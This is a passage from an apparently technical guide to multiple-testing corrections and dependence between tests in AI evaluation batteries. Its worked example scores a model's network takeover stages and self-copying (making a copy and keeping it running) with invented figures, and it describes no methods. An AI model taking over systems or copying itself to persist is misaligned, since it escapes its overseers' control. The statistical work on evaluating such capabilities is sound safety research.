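m · t / (number of flags left after filtering).

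Focused BH uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate is at most α and reports the filtered list. Without a filter, it is the same as BH.

The table applies Focused BH to the reference battery with a filter that keeps the furthest flagged stage in each chain.

| Cutoff | Flags before filtering | Flags after filtering | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0032 | A1 | A1 | 1.9% |
| 0.0094 | A1, A2 | A2 | 5.6% |
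| 0.0245 | A1, A2, A3, B1 | A3, B1 | 7.4% |
| 0.0579 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 | A3, B2 | 17.4% |
| 0.1221 | all six | A3, B3 | 36.6% |

At an FDR level of 5%, Focused BH reports only the foothold. BH followed by the same filter would have reported full control and the server, but without a valid guarantee on the FDR. Focused BH reports those two stages only if the evaluator accepts an FDR of about 7.4% or more. Its FDR estimate is cautious because the numerator allows for false flags at all six stages, including any that the filter would remove.

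Focused BH controls the FDR under positive dependence if the filter is monotonic, meaning that smaller p-values and a longer initial list of flags never leave fewer flags after filtering. A filter that keeps only the furthest flagged stages is monotonic on chains and trees, but not on graphs where a failure can have two parents, because flagging the child removes both parents and leaves one flag instead of two. Without monotonicity, the guarantee requires the p-value of each true null to be independent of all the others. The method does not rely on the implications, so it remains valid if one is wrong.

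Katsevich and colleagues tested 3,265 diseases for association with a genetic variant in the UK Biobank, a database of about half a million people, and kept only the most specific findings. BH followed by filtering gave 28 associations, but it doesn't guarantee control of the false discovery rate after filtering. Focused BH, which does, gave 24. A Holm-type procedure that controls the familywise error rate gave 13. Focused BH lost few findings here, but in the reference battery it reduced the filtered flags from two to one.

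### Procedures that move down a hierarchy

Some FDR procedures test from the top of a hierarchy downwards, so their results are coherent. Yekutieli's 2008 procedure for trees applies BH to the nulls at the top, then applies it separately to the children of each rejected null. If every application uses level q and the tree has D levels, the FDR among the most specific findings is at most

2 · D · q · δ,

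where δ depends on the problem but is usually near 1 and never above 1.44. The proof assumes independent p-values. With δ taken as 1, an evaluator who wants an FDR of 5% on a three-level tree therefore runs each BH at 0.05/6, or 0.0083. On the reference battery, this would flag only the foothold, and even that flag would lack a guarantee because the stages share runs.

Yekutieli's procedure works best when the false nulls are concentrated in one part of the tree. In simulations by Katsevich and colleagues, it performed better than Focused BH when all the effects were in one branch and worse when they were scattered. In the UK Biobank data, it found only one of the associations, which were spread over many kinds of disease.

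Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, developed procedures for dependent tests. They test the hierarchy one level at a time and consider only nulls whose parents they have already rejected. Let ℓ be the number of leaves in the whole hierarchy, ℓ_i the number at or below null i, and m_i the number of nulls in the branch that starts at i, including i itself. If r is the total number of rejections so far, including those at the current level, the threshold under positive dependence is

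α_i(r) = α · (ℓ_i/ℓ) · (m_i + r − 1)/m_i.

The first two factors give Meinshausen's familywise threshold for a tree, and the last factor loosens it as rejections accumulate. At each level, the procedure uses the largest r that is consistent with its own thresholds, much as BH does.

Lynch and Guo handle any kind of dependence by dividing the threshold by a constant based on the null's place in the hierarchy. The constants for the three levels of the reference battery are 1.25, 1.45 and 1.62.

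| Stage of each chain | p-values (takeover, self-copying) | Threshold, positive dependence | Threshold, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0032, 0.0245 | 0.0333 | 0.0267 |
| Second | 0.0094, 0.0579 | 0.0625 | 0.0345 |
| Third | 0.0245, 0.1221 | 0.1500 | 0.0619 |

The version for any dependence flags the same four stages as BH. The version for positive dependence flags all six, including two that an uncorrected test at 5% would not flag. The definition of the FDR allows a threshold above 5%. In a single chain of three stages, if only the flag at the last stage is false, then one flag in three is false, so the chance of this error can be as high as 15% without taking the expected false share above 5%.

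Controlling the FDR is a poor standard for anyone who cares about the last stage in particular. Suppose the model keeps a copy running in exactly 10% of runs, so the null for B3 is true, while the other five stages are clear failures. The procedure flags B3 whenever it has eight or more successes, which happens 12.2% of the time. When that happens, one of the six flags is false, so the FDR is only about one-sixth of 12.2%, or 2%. If a flag for sustained self-copying could stop a release, the evaluator should control the error rate of that test directly.

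Lynch and Guo also give a stronger version for hierarchies in which results are positively dependent within each level but independent between levels. An evaluator could meet this condition by measuring each stage in separate runs, but counting all stages in the same runs would not meet it. In simulations with 1,000 leaves and independent tests, the stronger version sometimes had twice the power of Yekutieli's procedure. Ramdas and co-authors developed a related top-down procedure, DAGGER, for graphs in which a test can have several parents.

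### E-values

Another approach uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null. By Markov's inequality, if the null is true, the e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so an evaluator can reject a single null at the 5% level when its e-value is 20 or more.

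A likelihood ratio is a simple example. Before running the reference battery, the evaluator chooses an alternative rate, say 20%, to compare with the 10% threshold. After k successes in 50 runs, the e-value is the probability of the result at 20% divided by its probability at 10%:

e = 2^k · (8/9)^(50−k).

This gives 46.6 for the foothold, 20.7 for administrator rights, 9.2 for both full control and the server, 4.1 for making a copy, and 1.8 for keeping it running.

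The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on one another. The e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas published in 2022, therefore controls the FDR under any dependence. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and rejects the top r, where r is the largest number that satisfies

r · (r-th largest e-value) ≥ m/α.

For the reference battery, m/α is 120 and the products range from 10.9 to 46.6, so e-BH flags nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that e-BH has a reputation for low power.

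### Extending implications to the FDR

Shaffer's method gains power by ignoring impossible combinations of true and false nulls, but it controls the familywise error rate rather than the false discovery rate (FDR). Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025), in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control*, wrote that no existing FDR method could take such impossible combinations into account. Their paper and a parallel one were merged into the work by Xu and colleagues, who call the general result the e-closure principle.

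For each set S of nulls that could be exactly the true ones, the evaluator defines a number e_S whose expected value is at most 1 if S is the true set. The evaluator may then report a set of rejections R if, for every such S,

e_S ≥ (share of R that belongs to S)/α.

To prove this, let N be the set of true nulls. The false share is the share of R that belongs to N, and by the condition it is at most α · e_N. The expected value of e_N is at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. Xu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any procedure controlling the FDR is a special case of this one.

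Closed e-BH takes e_S to be the average of the e-values in S. It never rejects fewer hypotheses than e-BH and sometimes rejects more. If some combination of true nulls is impossible, the evaluator can also drop the condition for that set.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the gain with four models, here called W, X, Y and Z, and the six possible equalities between them. The e-value is 4/α for W = X, 1/α for both W = Y and W = Z, and zero for the other three. At α = 5%, these are 80, 20, 20, 0, 0 and 0. Ordinary e-BH multiplies each e-value by its rank and requires a product of at least 120. The largest product here is 80, so it finds no differences.

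Closed e-BH rejects W = X because every set containing this equality has an average e-value of at least 20. Even the full set of six equalities has an average of 120/6 = 20. But closed e-BH cannot also reject W = Y and W = Z. One of the sets it has to check contains W = Y and the three equalities among X, Y and Z. For this set, one of the three proposed rejections would be false, so the average e-value would have to be at least a third of 20, or about 6.7, but it is only 20/4 = 5.

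That set can't be exactly the true one, because if W equals Y and Y equals X, then W also equals X. Only 14 of the 63 non-empty sets of equalities are possible, and the evaluator can report that W differs from each of the other three models under all 14. The table shows the cases with more than one true equality.

| Models that are equal | Average e-value | Needed to report all three differences |
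|---|---|---|
| All four | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| W, X and Y (or W, X and Z) | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| W, Y and Z | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| X, Y and Z | 0 | 0 |
| W = X and Y = Z | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| W = Y and X = Z (or W = Z and X = Y) | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Ordinary e-BH finds no differences, closed e-BH finds one, and closed e-BH with restricted combinations finds three. The e-values are invented and were chosen to show the gain as clearly as possible. Two rows only just meet their requirements, so the result would not hold if the e-values were slightly smaller.

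In the reference battery, the principle again has to be applied without the redundant nulls. If all six nulls are true, the average of the six e-values is 15.3, which is below 20, so closed e-BH flags nothing. But all six nulls are true exactly when the nulls for the foothold and the server are true, and the average of those two e-values is 27.9. Averaging only the earliest true null in each chain lets the evaluator flag the foothold, administrator rights and the server. The most demanding case is when A2 and B1 are the earliest true nulls. Two of the three flags would then be false, so the average of the e-values for A2 and B1 must be at least 13.3, and it is 15.0.

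Full control narrowly misses being flagged. If A3 and B1 are the earliest true nulls, their average e-value is 9.2, but flagging full control would make two of the four flags false, which requires an average of 10. The closed test with p-values did flag full control, and it kept the stricter familywise guarantee. The implications therefore recover much, but not all, of the power that e-values lose here.

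In return, the evaluator can choose the most useful set after seeing the results, because the FDR guarantee holds for every set that meets the conditions. In this example, the evaluator can report all three flags, the foothold and administrator rights, or the foothold alone. A filter for the furthest stages would leave administrator rights and the server, but that pair does not meet the conditions.

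### A closed version of BH

Xu and colleagues listed improving BH itself as an open problem in earlier versions of their paper. Goeman solved it with closed BH, which never rejects fewer nulls than BH and sometimes rejects more. The improvement is possible because BH is stricter than it needs to be when some nulls are false. If only a third of the nulls are true, for example, BH at 5% keeps the FDR below a third of 5%.

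Closed BH turns p-values into e-values. For a cutoff a, the e-value is 1/a if the p-value is at most a, and zero otherwise. Suppose the evaluator wants to flag all m tests, and s of the nulls are true. The false share would be s/m, so the e-closure principle requires the average e-value of the true nulls to be at least s/(mα). If the k smallest p-values are all at most a, at least k + s − m of them belong to true nulls, and the average is at least (k + s − m)/(s · a). The requirement is therefore met if

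a ≤ (k + s − m) · m · α/s².

On the reference battery, closed BH finds a p-value that meets this threshold for every possible number of true nulls.

| True nulls, s | Rank used, k | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0083 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0245 | 0.0360 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0245 | 0.0375 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0579 | 0.0667 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.1221 | 0.1500 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.1221 | 0.3000 |

Closed BH flags all six stages without using any implications. As with the procedure of Lynch and Guo, it flags B3, which has a p-value of 0.12, partly because results elsewhere in the battery are strong. Goeman notes that adjusted p-values can be smaller than unadjusted ones, which can confuse users, and his software prevents this by default. This default changes only how the results look, since the procedure can still reject a null whose p-value is above α.

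The procedure is valid under PRDS, the same positive dependence that BH requires. Goeman also gives a weaker sufficient condition, that the expected average e-value of the true nulls is at most 1. This expectation could exceed 1 because closed BH chooses its cutoffs from the data. If it is at most γ, the FDR is at most γ · α. In simulations of 200 tests, two-sided tests sometimes violated the condition, but γ never exceeded 1.1, which would allow an FDR of up to 5.5%. The actual FDR stayed below 5% in every setting.

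The gains are largest when many nulls are false. Closed BH can improve on a slight refinement of BH only if that refinement rejects at least √m of the m nulls, which means seven in a battery of forty tests. On data from a clinical trial with 15 tests, closed BH made no more discoveries than BH. On an educational data set with 34 tests, it raised the number of discoveries at the 5% level from 11 to 12, and on one with 4,919 genes, from 1,340 to 1,412.

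These are standard data sets from the multiple-testing literature, not AI evaluations. The four-model example uses invented e-values. Farzaneh and Simeone's prompt-selection experiment used language-model data, but its graph contained no implications, so it did not test the gain from using them.

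## What dependence between tests does to error rates

Tests in a battery often share runs, questions, models or graders, so their results tend to rise and fall together. This dependence can substantially change the rate of false findings. Some procedures control their error rate under any dependence, while others, including the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, are guaranteed to do so only under certain kinds.

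### Implication, dependence and correlated abilities

In *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, Hommel (1988) distinguished implications between null hypotheses from dependence between test results, and thought that dependence would be harder to exploit.

Logical implication between hypotheses and statistical dependence between their test results can each occur without the other. If an evaluator measures footholds in one batch of 50 runs and full control in another, the null for the foothold still implies the null for full control, but the two p-values are independent because chance variation in one batch doesn't affect the other. An evaluator might instead score one set of 200 responses for two unrelated faults, flattery and false medical claims. If long responses tend to contain both, a sample that happens to include many long responses raises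 both counts. The results are then dependent, even though a model can have either fault without the other.

Abilities can also be correlated across models. For instance, models that program well may tend to be good at breaking into networks. But the two true rates are fixed for any one model, so if the evaluator measures them in separate runs, the p-values are independent however strong the correlation is. The correlation therefore doesn't change the error rate of a battery run on one model.

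The reference battery has both implication and dependence within each chain, because the three stages are nested and share their runs, but it has neither between chains.

### How dependence changes the familywise error rate

Suppose all six null hypotheses in a battery are true and each test has an error probability of exactly 5%. The chance of at least one false positive depends on how often the errors coincide.

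| How the six results are related | FWER, no correction | FWER, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| All six always agree | 5% | 0.8% |
| Two independent chains, with full agreement inside each | 9.75% | 1.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons of four equal models (simulated) | 19.2% | 4.2% |
| Independent | 26.5% | 4.9% |
| No two tests ever reject together | 30% | 5% |

If six tests form two independent chains and the tests within each chain are identical, there are effectively only two tests, and the uncorrected familywise error rate is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by six when dividing by two would be enough, so the corrected error rate is only about a third of the 5% allowed.

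The simulated figures come from 2,000 repetitions of Mandujano Reyes's four-model comparison, and the standard error of the 19.2% is 0.9 percentage points. Each of the six comparisons shares a model with four of the other five, so one model's lucky score shifts three differences at once. For paired tests of equally correlated models, this sharing alone gives a rate of about 20%. The rate does not depend on how similar the models' answers are, because subtracting one score from another removes what the models have in common. Mandujano Reyes also ran a joint test of whether all four models are equal, which gave a false positive in 5.2% of repetitions.

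In the reference battery, uncorrected testing happens to keep the familywise error rate below 5%. A later stage never has more successes than an earlier one, so a false flag in a chain requires a false flag at the chain's first true null. The probability of a false flag there is at most 2.45% with 50 runs and a cut-off of ten successes. For the two chains together, the familywise rate is at most 1 − 0.9755², or about 4.8%. If a different number of runs brought each test's error probability close to 5%, the familywise rate could approach 9.75%.

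Positive dependence makes Bonferroni too strict but Fisher's combination test too lenient. Fisher's test of an intersection computes −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the m p-values and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. This distribution is correct only if the p-values are independent. Suppose six graders score the same transcripts and agree on everything, giving six copies of one result with p = 0.10. Fisher's statistic is then 27.6, which gives a combined p-value of 0.006. At the 5% level, the test rejects whenever the common p-value of the six copies is below 0.173, so its false positive rate is 17.3%. Bonferroni's rate on the same copies is 0.8%.

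### What each procedure assumes

| Procedure | Controls | Assumption about dependence | Flags in the reference battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | FWER | none | 1 |
| Holm | FWER | none | 2 |
| Closed Bonferroni, redundant nulls left out | FWER | none | 4 |
| Šidák | FWER | independence | 1 |
| Hochberg | FWER | independence or positive dependence | 2 |
| Hommel | FWER | independence or positive dependence | 2 |
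| BH | FDR | independence or positive dependence | 4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | FDR | none | 1 |

Šidák's correction solves the formula for independent tests exactly, which gives a level of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m) per test. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that this level can be too high when the p-values are negatively correlated, but the familywise error rate can exceed α only slightly. With α = 5% and six tests, the union bound limits it to 6 × 0.00851, or 5.11%, and the bound never exceeds 5.13% for any number of tests. Šidák's advantage over Bonferroni is also small. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), correcting for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard multiplies the number of questions an evaluator needs by 2.11 with Bonferroni and by 2.10 with Šidák.

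There is seldom a reason to rely on the assumption behind Šidák's correction. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitoring system that can run two detectors in parallel with this correction, but concedes that nobody has established a condition under which it is valid for them. The reported results use only one detector. For two detectors and an overall error rate of 0.05, the per-test level is 0.0253 under Šidák's correction and 0.0250 under Bonferroni's.

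Simes' test of an intersection offers a larger gain. It sorts the m p-values and rejects if, for some i, the i-th smallest is at most iα/m. Bonferroni's test checks only the smallest. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, Simes' test falsely rejects with probability exactly α. With α = 5%, it also falsely rejects exactly 5% of the time on six identical copies of one test, where Bonferroni's test is far too strict and Fisher's far too lenient.

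Simes suggested, for exploratory work, rejecting every null up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold. BH later used this rule to control the false discovery rate, but it doesn't control the familywise error rate even if the tests are independent. In Hommel's example of 100 tests, 50 nulls are true and the other 50 are so badly wrong that their tests always reject. The rule then makes at least one false rejection 72.5% of the time, although its false discovery rate is only 2.5%.

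Hommel's procedure controls the familywise error rate with a closed test that applies Simes' test to each intersection of nulls. To avoid listing the intersections, the evaluator sorts the p-values in ascending order and finds the largest j for which the last j p-values exceed α/j, 2α/j, …, α, respectively. The evaluator then rejects every null with a p-value of at most α/j, or rejects all the nulls if there is no such j. In the reference battery j is 3, since 0.0245, 0.0579 and 0.1221 exceed 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05, respectively. The procedure therefore flags the foothold and administrator rights, whose p-values are at most 0.0167.

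Hochberg's procedure is simpler and slightly less powerful. It compares the p-values with Holm's thresholds, starting from the largest, and stops at the first one that meets its threshold. It then rejects the null for that p-value and all nulls with smaller p-values. Both procedures are valid whenever Simes' test is valid for every intersection of true nulls.

Implications can strengthen Hommel's procedure just as they strengthen Holm's, by limiting j to numbers of nulls that can all be true while the rest are false. Hommel illustrates this with ten p-values: 0.0021, 0.0074, 0.0093, 0.0106, 0.0121, 0.0218, 0.0238, 0.0352, 0.0466 and 0.0605. In the version with implications, the p-values come from the ten pairwise comparisons of five groups.

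| Procedure | Rejections, out of 10 | Uses implications | Needs Simes' test to be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 1 | no | no |
| Hochberg | 1 | no | yes |
| Shaffer, simpler version | 2 | yes | no |
| Hommel | 3 | no | yes |
| Hommel with implications | 5 | yes | yes |

Hommel used simulation to check the assumption for such comparisons. In 20,000 repetitions with five equal groups, the error rate was 4.4% for Simes' test and 4.0% for Bonferroni's. For smaller sets of equalities, the rates were even closer, and none exceeded 5%.

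In the reference battery, an evaluator can combine both kinds of knowledge. Within a chain, the implications make the later nulls redundant. The two chains use separate runs, so Simes' test is valid for any pair of nulls from different chains. Using Simes' test for these pairs leaves the four flags unchanged but lowers the server stage's adjusted p-value from 0.049 to 0.0245, which is its uncorrected p-value.

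The gains are smaller in simulations designed to resemble AI evaluations. Arawjo compared the procedures on simulated pass/fail data with 15 to 1,000 items and 3 to 20 options. Holm's procedure detected the best option 21.9% of the time, Hochberg's 22.0%, and Shaffer's 22.8%. Using the implications, which are certain to hold in such comparisons, therefore added more power than Hochberg's extra assumption. Holm's and Shaffer's procedures had an average familywise error rate of 2.3%, less than half the rate they allow, and with 15 items it was 0.2%.

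### Positive dependence

PRDS, the positive dependence that BH's guarantee allows, stands for positive regression dependence on a subset. Its formal definition uses increasing sets. A set of possible results is increasing if raising one or more of the p-values never takes a result out of the set. One example is the set of results in which the other five p-values all exceed 0.2. PRDS requires that, for every true null i and every increasing set D,

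P((p₁, …, p_m) ∈ D | p_i ≤ t) never decreases as t increases.

In the simpler wording of *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), learning that the p-value of a true null is small must not make small p-values in other tests less likely. One-sided tests based on normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no two statistics are negatively correlated, a result that *Testing over a continuum of null hypotheses with False Discovery Rate control* (2011) credits to Benjamini and Yekutieli.

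AI evaluations can easily violate the PRDS condition. If an evaluator sorts the same responses into "complies", "refuses" and "evades", each extra refusal leaves one fewer response for the other categories, so the counts are negatively correlated. Comparisons between models can also be negatively correlated, because a lucky score for model Y makes Y look better against Z and X look worse against Y. In a battery with many such tests, PRDS can't be used to guarantee that BH controls the false discovery rate, although BH may still work well.

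Simes' test, and with it Hommel's procedure, needs a weaker condition called PRDN, which applies only to the p-values of true nulls. PRDS also restricts how those relate to the p-values of false nulls, about which an evaluator usually knows little. Xu and colleagues cite a result by Su on what happens to BH if only PRDN holds. When BH runs at level α′, its false discovery rate is at most

α′ · (1 + ln(1/α′)).

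At α′ = 5% this limit is 20%. To guarantee 5%, the evaluator would have to run BH at about 0.87%.

### The price of assuming nothing

Under arbitrary dependence, BH at level α with m tests can have a false discovery rate as high as α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For example, with two tests of true nulls, BH at 5% rejects something if either p-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. Suppose that whenever one p-value is below 0.025, the other is above 0.05, but p-values between 0.025 and 0.05 always occur together. The first test alone then causes a rejection 2.5% of the time, the second alone another 2.5%, and both together another 2.5%. The false discovery rate is the total, 7.5%, or 5% × (1 + 1/2).

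With m tests, the worst case is similar. For each i from 1 to m, p-values between (i − 1)α/m and iα/m always occur in groups of exactly i, and that band adds α/i to the error rate. Hommel calls such patterns "rather pathological", and it is hard to think of an AI battery that would produce them.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY) procedure guards against them by running BH at a level divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The divisor is 2.45 for six tests and 5.19 for a hundred, and it grows roughly as the logarithm of m. On the reference battery, the first threshold falls from 0.0083 to 0.0034 and the fourth from 0.0333 to 0.0136. BY flags only the foothold, whose p-value is 0.0032. For batteries of fewer than about 175 tests, BY is still less strict than running BH at the level Su's result requires.

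Xu and colleagues used the e-closure principle to build a closed version of BY that never makes fewer discoveries than BY and, like BY, needs no assumption about dependence. BY always uses the divisor for the whole battery, while closed BY goes through each possible set of true nulls and uses the divisor for a battery the size of that set, so it is less strict when few nulls are true. The table gives the number of discoveries on six standard data sets, none of them from AI.

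| Number of tests | BY at 5% | Closed BY at 5% | BY at 10% | Closed BY at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 34 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 50 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 225 | 275 |
| 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 779 | 866 |
| 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 743 | 799 |

Closed BY recovers only some of the findings that BY loses relative to BH. Among the 34 tests, BH finds 11 effects at the 5% level. BY misses five of these, and closed BY recovers two of the five. Among the 4,919 genes, BH finds 1,340. BY misses 726 of these, and closed BY recovers 63 of the 726.

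On the reference battery, closed BY still flags only the foothold. If the evaluator leaves out the redundant nulls, closed BY flags four stages. But the closed Bonferroni test flags the same four, is also valid under any dependence, and controls the stricter familywise error rate. BY therefore has little advantage for a small battery made of a few chains.

Most researchers don't accept BY's stricter threshold. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes an "off-label" use of BH where PRDS does not hold, based partly on a belief that BH is usually conservative under realistic dependence. The simulations in *Effects of dependence in high-dimensional multiple testing problems* give this belief some support, since an adaptive version of BH remained conservative under every correlation structure tried. *Multiple testing under negative dependence*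 (2022) adds some theoretical reassurance by proving a bound on BH's false discovery rate under negative dependence that avoids the logarithmic factor.

For *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (2025), Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues searched eight journals for studies of DNA methylation, a field where tests are strongly dependent. Of the articles that named one of three common corrections, about 57% used Bonferroni and 31% used BH, but fewer than 2% used BY.

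### Dependence within a single test

All these procedures, including Bonferroni, assume that each p-value is valid by itself. Dependence between the items or runs within a single test can break this assumption, and no correction for multiple testing fixes the problem.

Suppose the 50 takeover runs use ten network layouts, with five runs on each, and that the model either succeeds in all five runs on a layout or in none. If the model can succeed on 10% of layouts in general, its true success rate is at the threshold. It will reach ten successes if it succeeds on at least two of the ten layouts, which happens 26% of the time. The binomial calculation, which treats the 50 runs as independent, gives 2.45%. Reaching Bonferroni's cut-off of twelve successes requires at least three layouts, which happens 7% of the time, so this test alone would exceed the 5% allowed for the whole battery.

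Questions in a benchmark form clusters too, for example when several ask about the same passage or translate the same problem. If every cluster has c questions and the scores on any two questions in a cluster have correlation r, the true variance of the average score is

1 + (c − 1) · r

times the variance that a naive calculation gives. With twelve questions per cluster, a correlation of only 0.09 is enough to make the true standard error 1.4 times the naive one.

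Mandujano Reyes simulated 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions at three strengths of clustering. On average, the true standard error was 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one. He notes that Miller found ratios of up to 3 on real benchmarks of reading comprehension and translated mathematics. The table shows how these ratios affect the error rates of a nominal 5% two-sided test and of six independent tests with a Bonferroni correction.

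| True standard error ÷ naive one | Error rate of one test | FWER of six tests after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1.4 | 16% | 31% |
| 1.6 | 22% | 47% |
| 2.1 | 35% | 76% |
| 3.0 | 51% | 94% |

Bonferroni makes each test stricter, but it starts from p-values that are far too small. The evaluator has to correct the standard error first. Miller's formula adds to the naive variance a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster:

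(1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄), summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j within a cluster,

where s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions. Another option is a mixed model, which estimates the variation between clusters directly. It needs checking, because on weakly clustered pass/fail data Mandujano Reyes found that the software could estimate this variation as exactly zero and so reveal no clustering at all.

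### Six models on the same questions

Comparisons between models are more precise when the models answer the same questions. If two models tend to miss the same questions, the difference between their scores varies less than it would on separate sets of questions. Mandujano Reyes shows this by testing six open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions that represent all 14 subjects in proportion. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

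Pairing the answers by question reduced the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3. A joint test of whether all six models are equal gave p = 0.013 without pairing and p = 0.0005 with it. Pairing did not change the number of individual differences that passed an uncorrected 5% test.

Clustering by subject mattered much less here than it does for a single model's score. Every model answered questions from every subject, so a hard subject lowers all the scores, and its effect mostly cancels out of the differences between them. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a mixed model with a term for subject but none for question, and its standard errors were about as large as those without pairing. Adding a term for question reduced them to the paired level. Neither analysis allows for models being strong in different subjects, which would make the differences cluster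 by subject. That clustering matters if the conclusions are meant to extend to other subjects.

The next table compares corrections on the two analyses. Mandujano Reyes reports the results for Bonferroni and Tukey's test, and for Holm's procedure on the paired tests. The other entries come from applying each procedure to his published differences and standard errors.

| Procedure | Differences found, paired tests | Differences found, mixed model |
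|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 3 | 2 |
| Holm | 3 | 3 |
| Tukey | – | 3 |
| Shaffer, simpler version | 3 | 4 |
| BH | 5 | 5 |

Bonferroni finds one fewer significant difference in the mixed model because the p-value for Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B rises to 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign that borderline rankings can be fragile. The difference remains significant under Holm's procedure, whose threshold at that step is 0.0038.

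Shaffer's procedure finds a fourth difference in the mixed model, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. After the first rejection, at most ten of the fifteen equalities can be true, so the threshold is 0.0050, just above the p-value of about 0.0048. Using the implications between hypotheses therefore reveals an extra difference in real AI data, but only narrowly, and the gain disappears with the paired tests, where the p-value is 0.009.

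Tukey's test uses the known dependence between pairwise comparisons and is exact when every model answers the same number of questions and the errors are independent. In the mixed model it is only an approximation. All five differences are significant under BH, but the usual proof that BH controls the false discovery rate doesn't apply here because some of the comparisons are negatively correlated. BY controls that rate under any dependence, and three differences are significant under it with the paired tests.

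### A controlled average and a bad battery

Even when BH's guarantee holds, strong positive dependence can produce many false flags in a single report. Suppose a battery has 80 tests, 20 with an obvious failure and 60 where the null is true. If the tests are independent, BH at 5% has a false discovery rate of 60/80 × 5%, or 3.75%. A typical report then contains the 20 correct flags and about one false flag.

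Now suppose the 60 tests of true nulls all depend on the same sample of runs so strongly that they always give the same p-value. BH flags all 60 whenever that p-value is at most 0.05. In 95% of batteries the report contains no false flags, and in the other 5%, 60 of its 80 flags are false. The false discovery rate is again 3.75% (5% × 75%), even though all the false flags are concentrated in one report out of twenty.

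An average across batteries can hide a large number of false flags in one battery, because each battery counts once however many it contains. Adding more tests doesn't always solve this problem. *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) shows that the share of false findings in a single large study settles at or below the target when dependence is weak, but may not when it is strong.

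Kanduri and colleagues measured the effect on biological data. They simulated 10,000 data sets of 10,000 correlated measurements each, with every null true, and applied BH at 5%. More than 95% of the data sets produced no findings, in line with BH's guarantee. In some of the rest, BH flagged as many as 20% of the measurements. They also took real data on about 65 metabolites (small molecules the body produces) and shuffled the group labels so that any finding had to be false. About 96% of these data sets produced no findings, but in the worst cases about 85% of the metabolites appeared to differ between the groups.

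They then compared several corrections. Procedures that control the familywise error rate consistently flagged few true nulls but also detected the fewest real effects. BH detected the most real effects but often flagged many true nulls, while BY fell in between. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BH, because about 60 of the roughly 160 data sets were chosen for having many false findings under BH.

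Kanduri and colleagues warn that when tests are dependent, hundreds of findings can all be false, though researchers often assume they cannot. In one of the affected data sets, the falsely flagged measurements were much more strongly correlated with one another than randomly chosen ones were. An evaluator who gets 60 flags at once should therefore check whether they come from the same runs, prompts or grader before counting them as 60 separate pieces of evidence.

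## Measuring dependence by resampling

Holm's and Shaffer's procedures remain valid under every form of dependence. An evaluator who has the result of every run or question can instead estimate how the tests depend on one another and correct only for that dependence. The usual method is resampling, in which a computer draws thousands of artificial data sets from the real one and records how much the results vary by chance.

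### The largest of several correlated statistics

Suppose every test in a family has a statistic, such as the difference between two models' scores divided by its standard error, and the evaluator rejects a null when its statistic exceeds a common cut-off. At least one false rejection occurs exactly when the largest statistic among the true nulls exceeds the cut-off. To hold the familywise error rate (FWER) at 5%, the evaluator therefore sets the cut-off at the value that this largest statistic exceeds 5% of the time.

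For a single two-sided test that value is 1.96. For six independent tests it is 2.63, because the largest of six separate draws is more likely to be extreme than a single draw. If the six statistics are always equal, the largest is the same as any one of them, and 1.96 is enough. Correlated statistics usually need a value between 1.96 and 2.63, but Bonferroni's cut-off for six tests is 2.64 however correlated they are.

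Tukey's test gives the exact threshold for pairwise comparisons of models whose scores are equally variable and equally correlated. The table shows this threshold as a p-value.

| Models | Comparisons | Bonferroni | Exact, from the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 0.0191 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 0.0102 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0033 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.00026 | 0.00040 |

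For twenty models, the exact p-value threshold is about one and a half times Bonferroni's, but this lowers the required difference only from 3.65 standard errors to 3.54.

### The Romano–Wolf procedure

Tukey's test requires the correlations to follow a known pattern, but the procedure Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published in 2005 estimates the pattern from the data. For several models that have answered the same n questions, the procedure works as follows.

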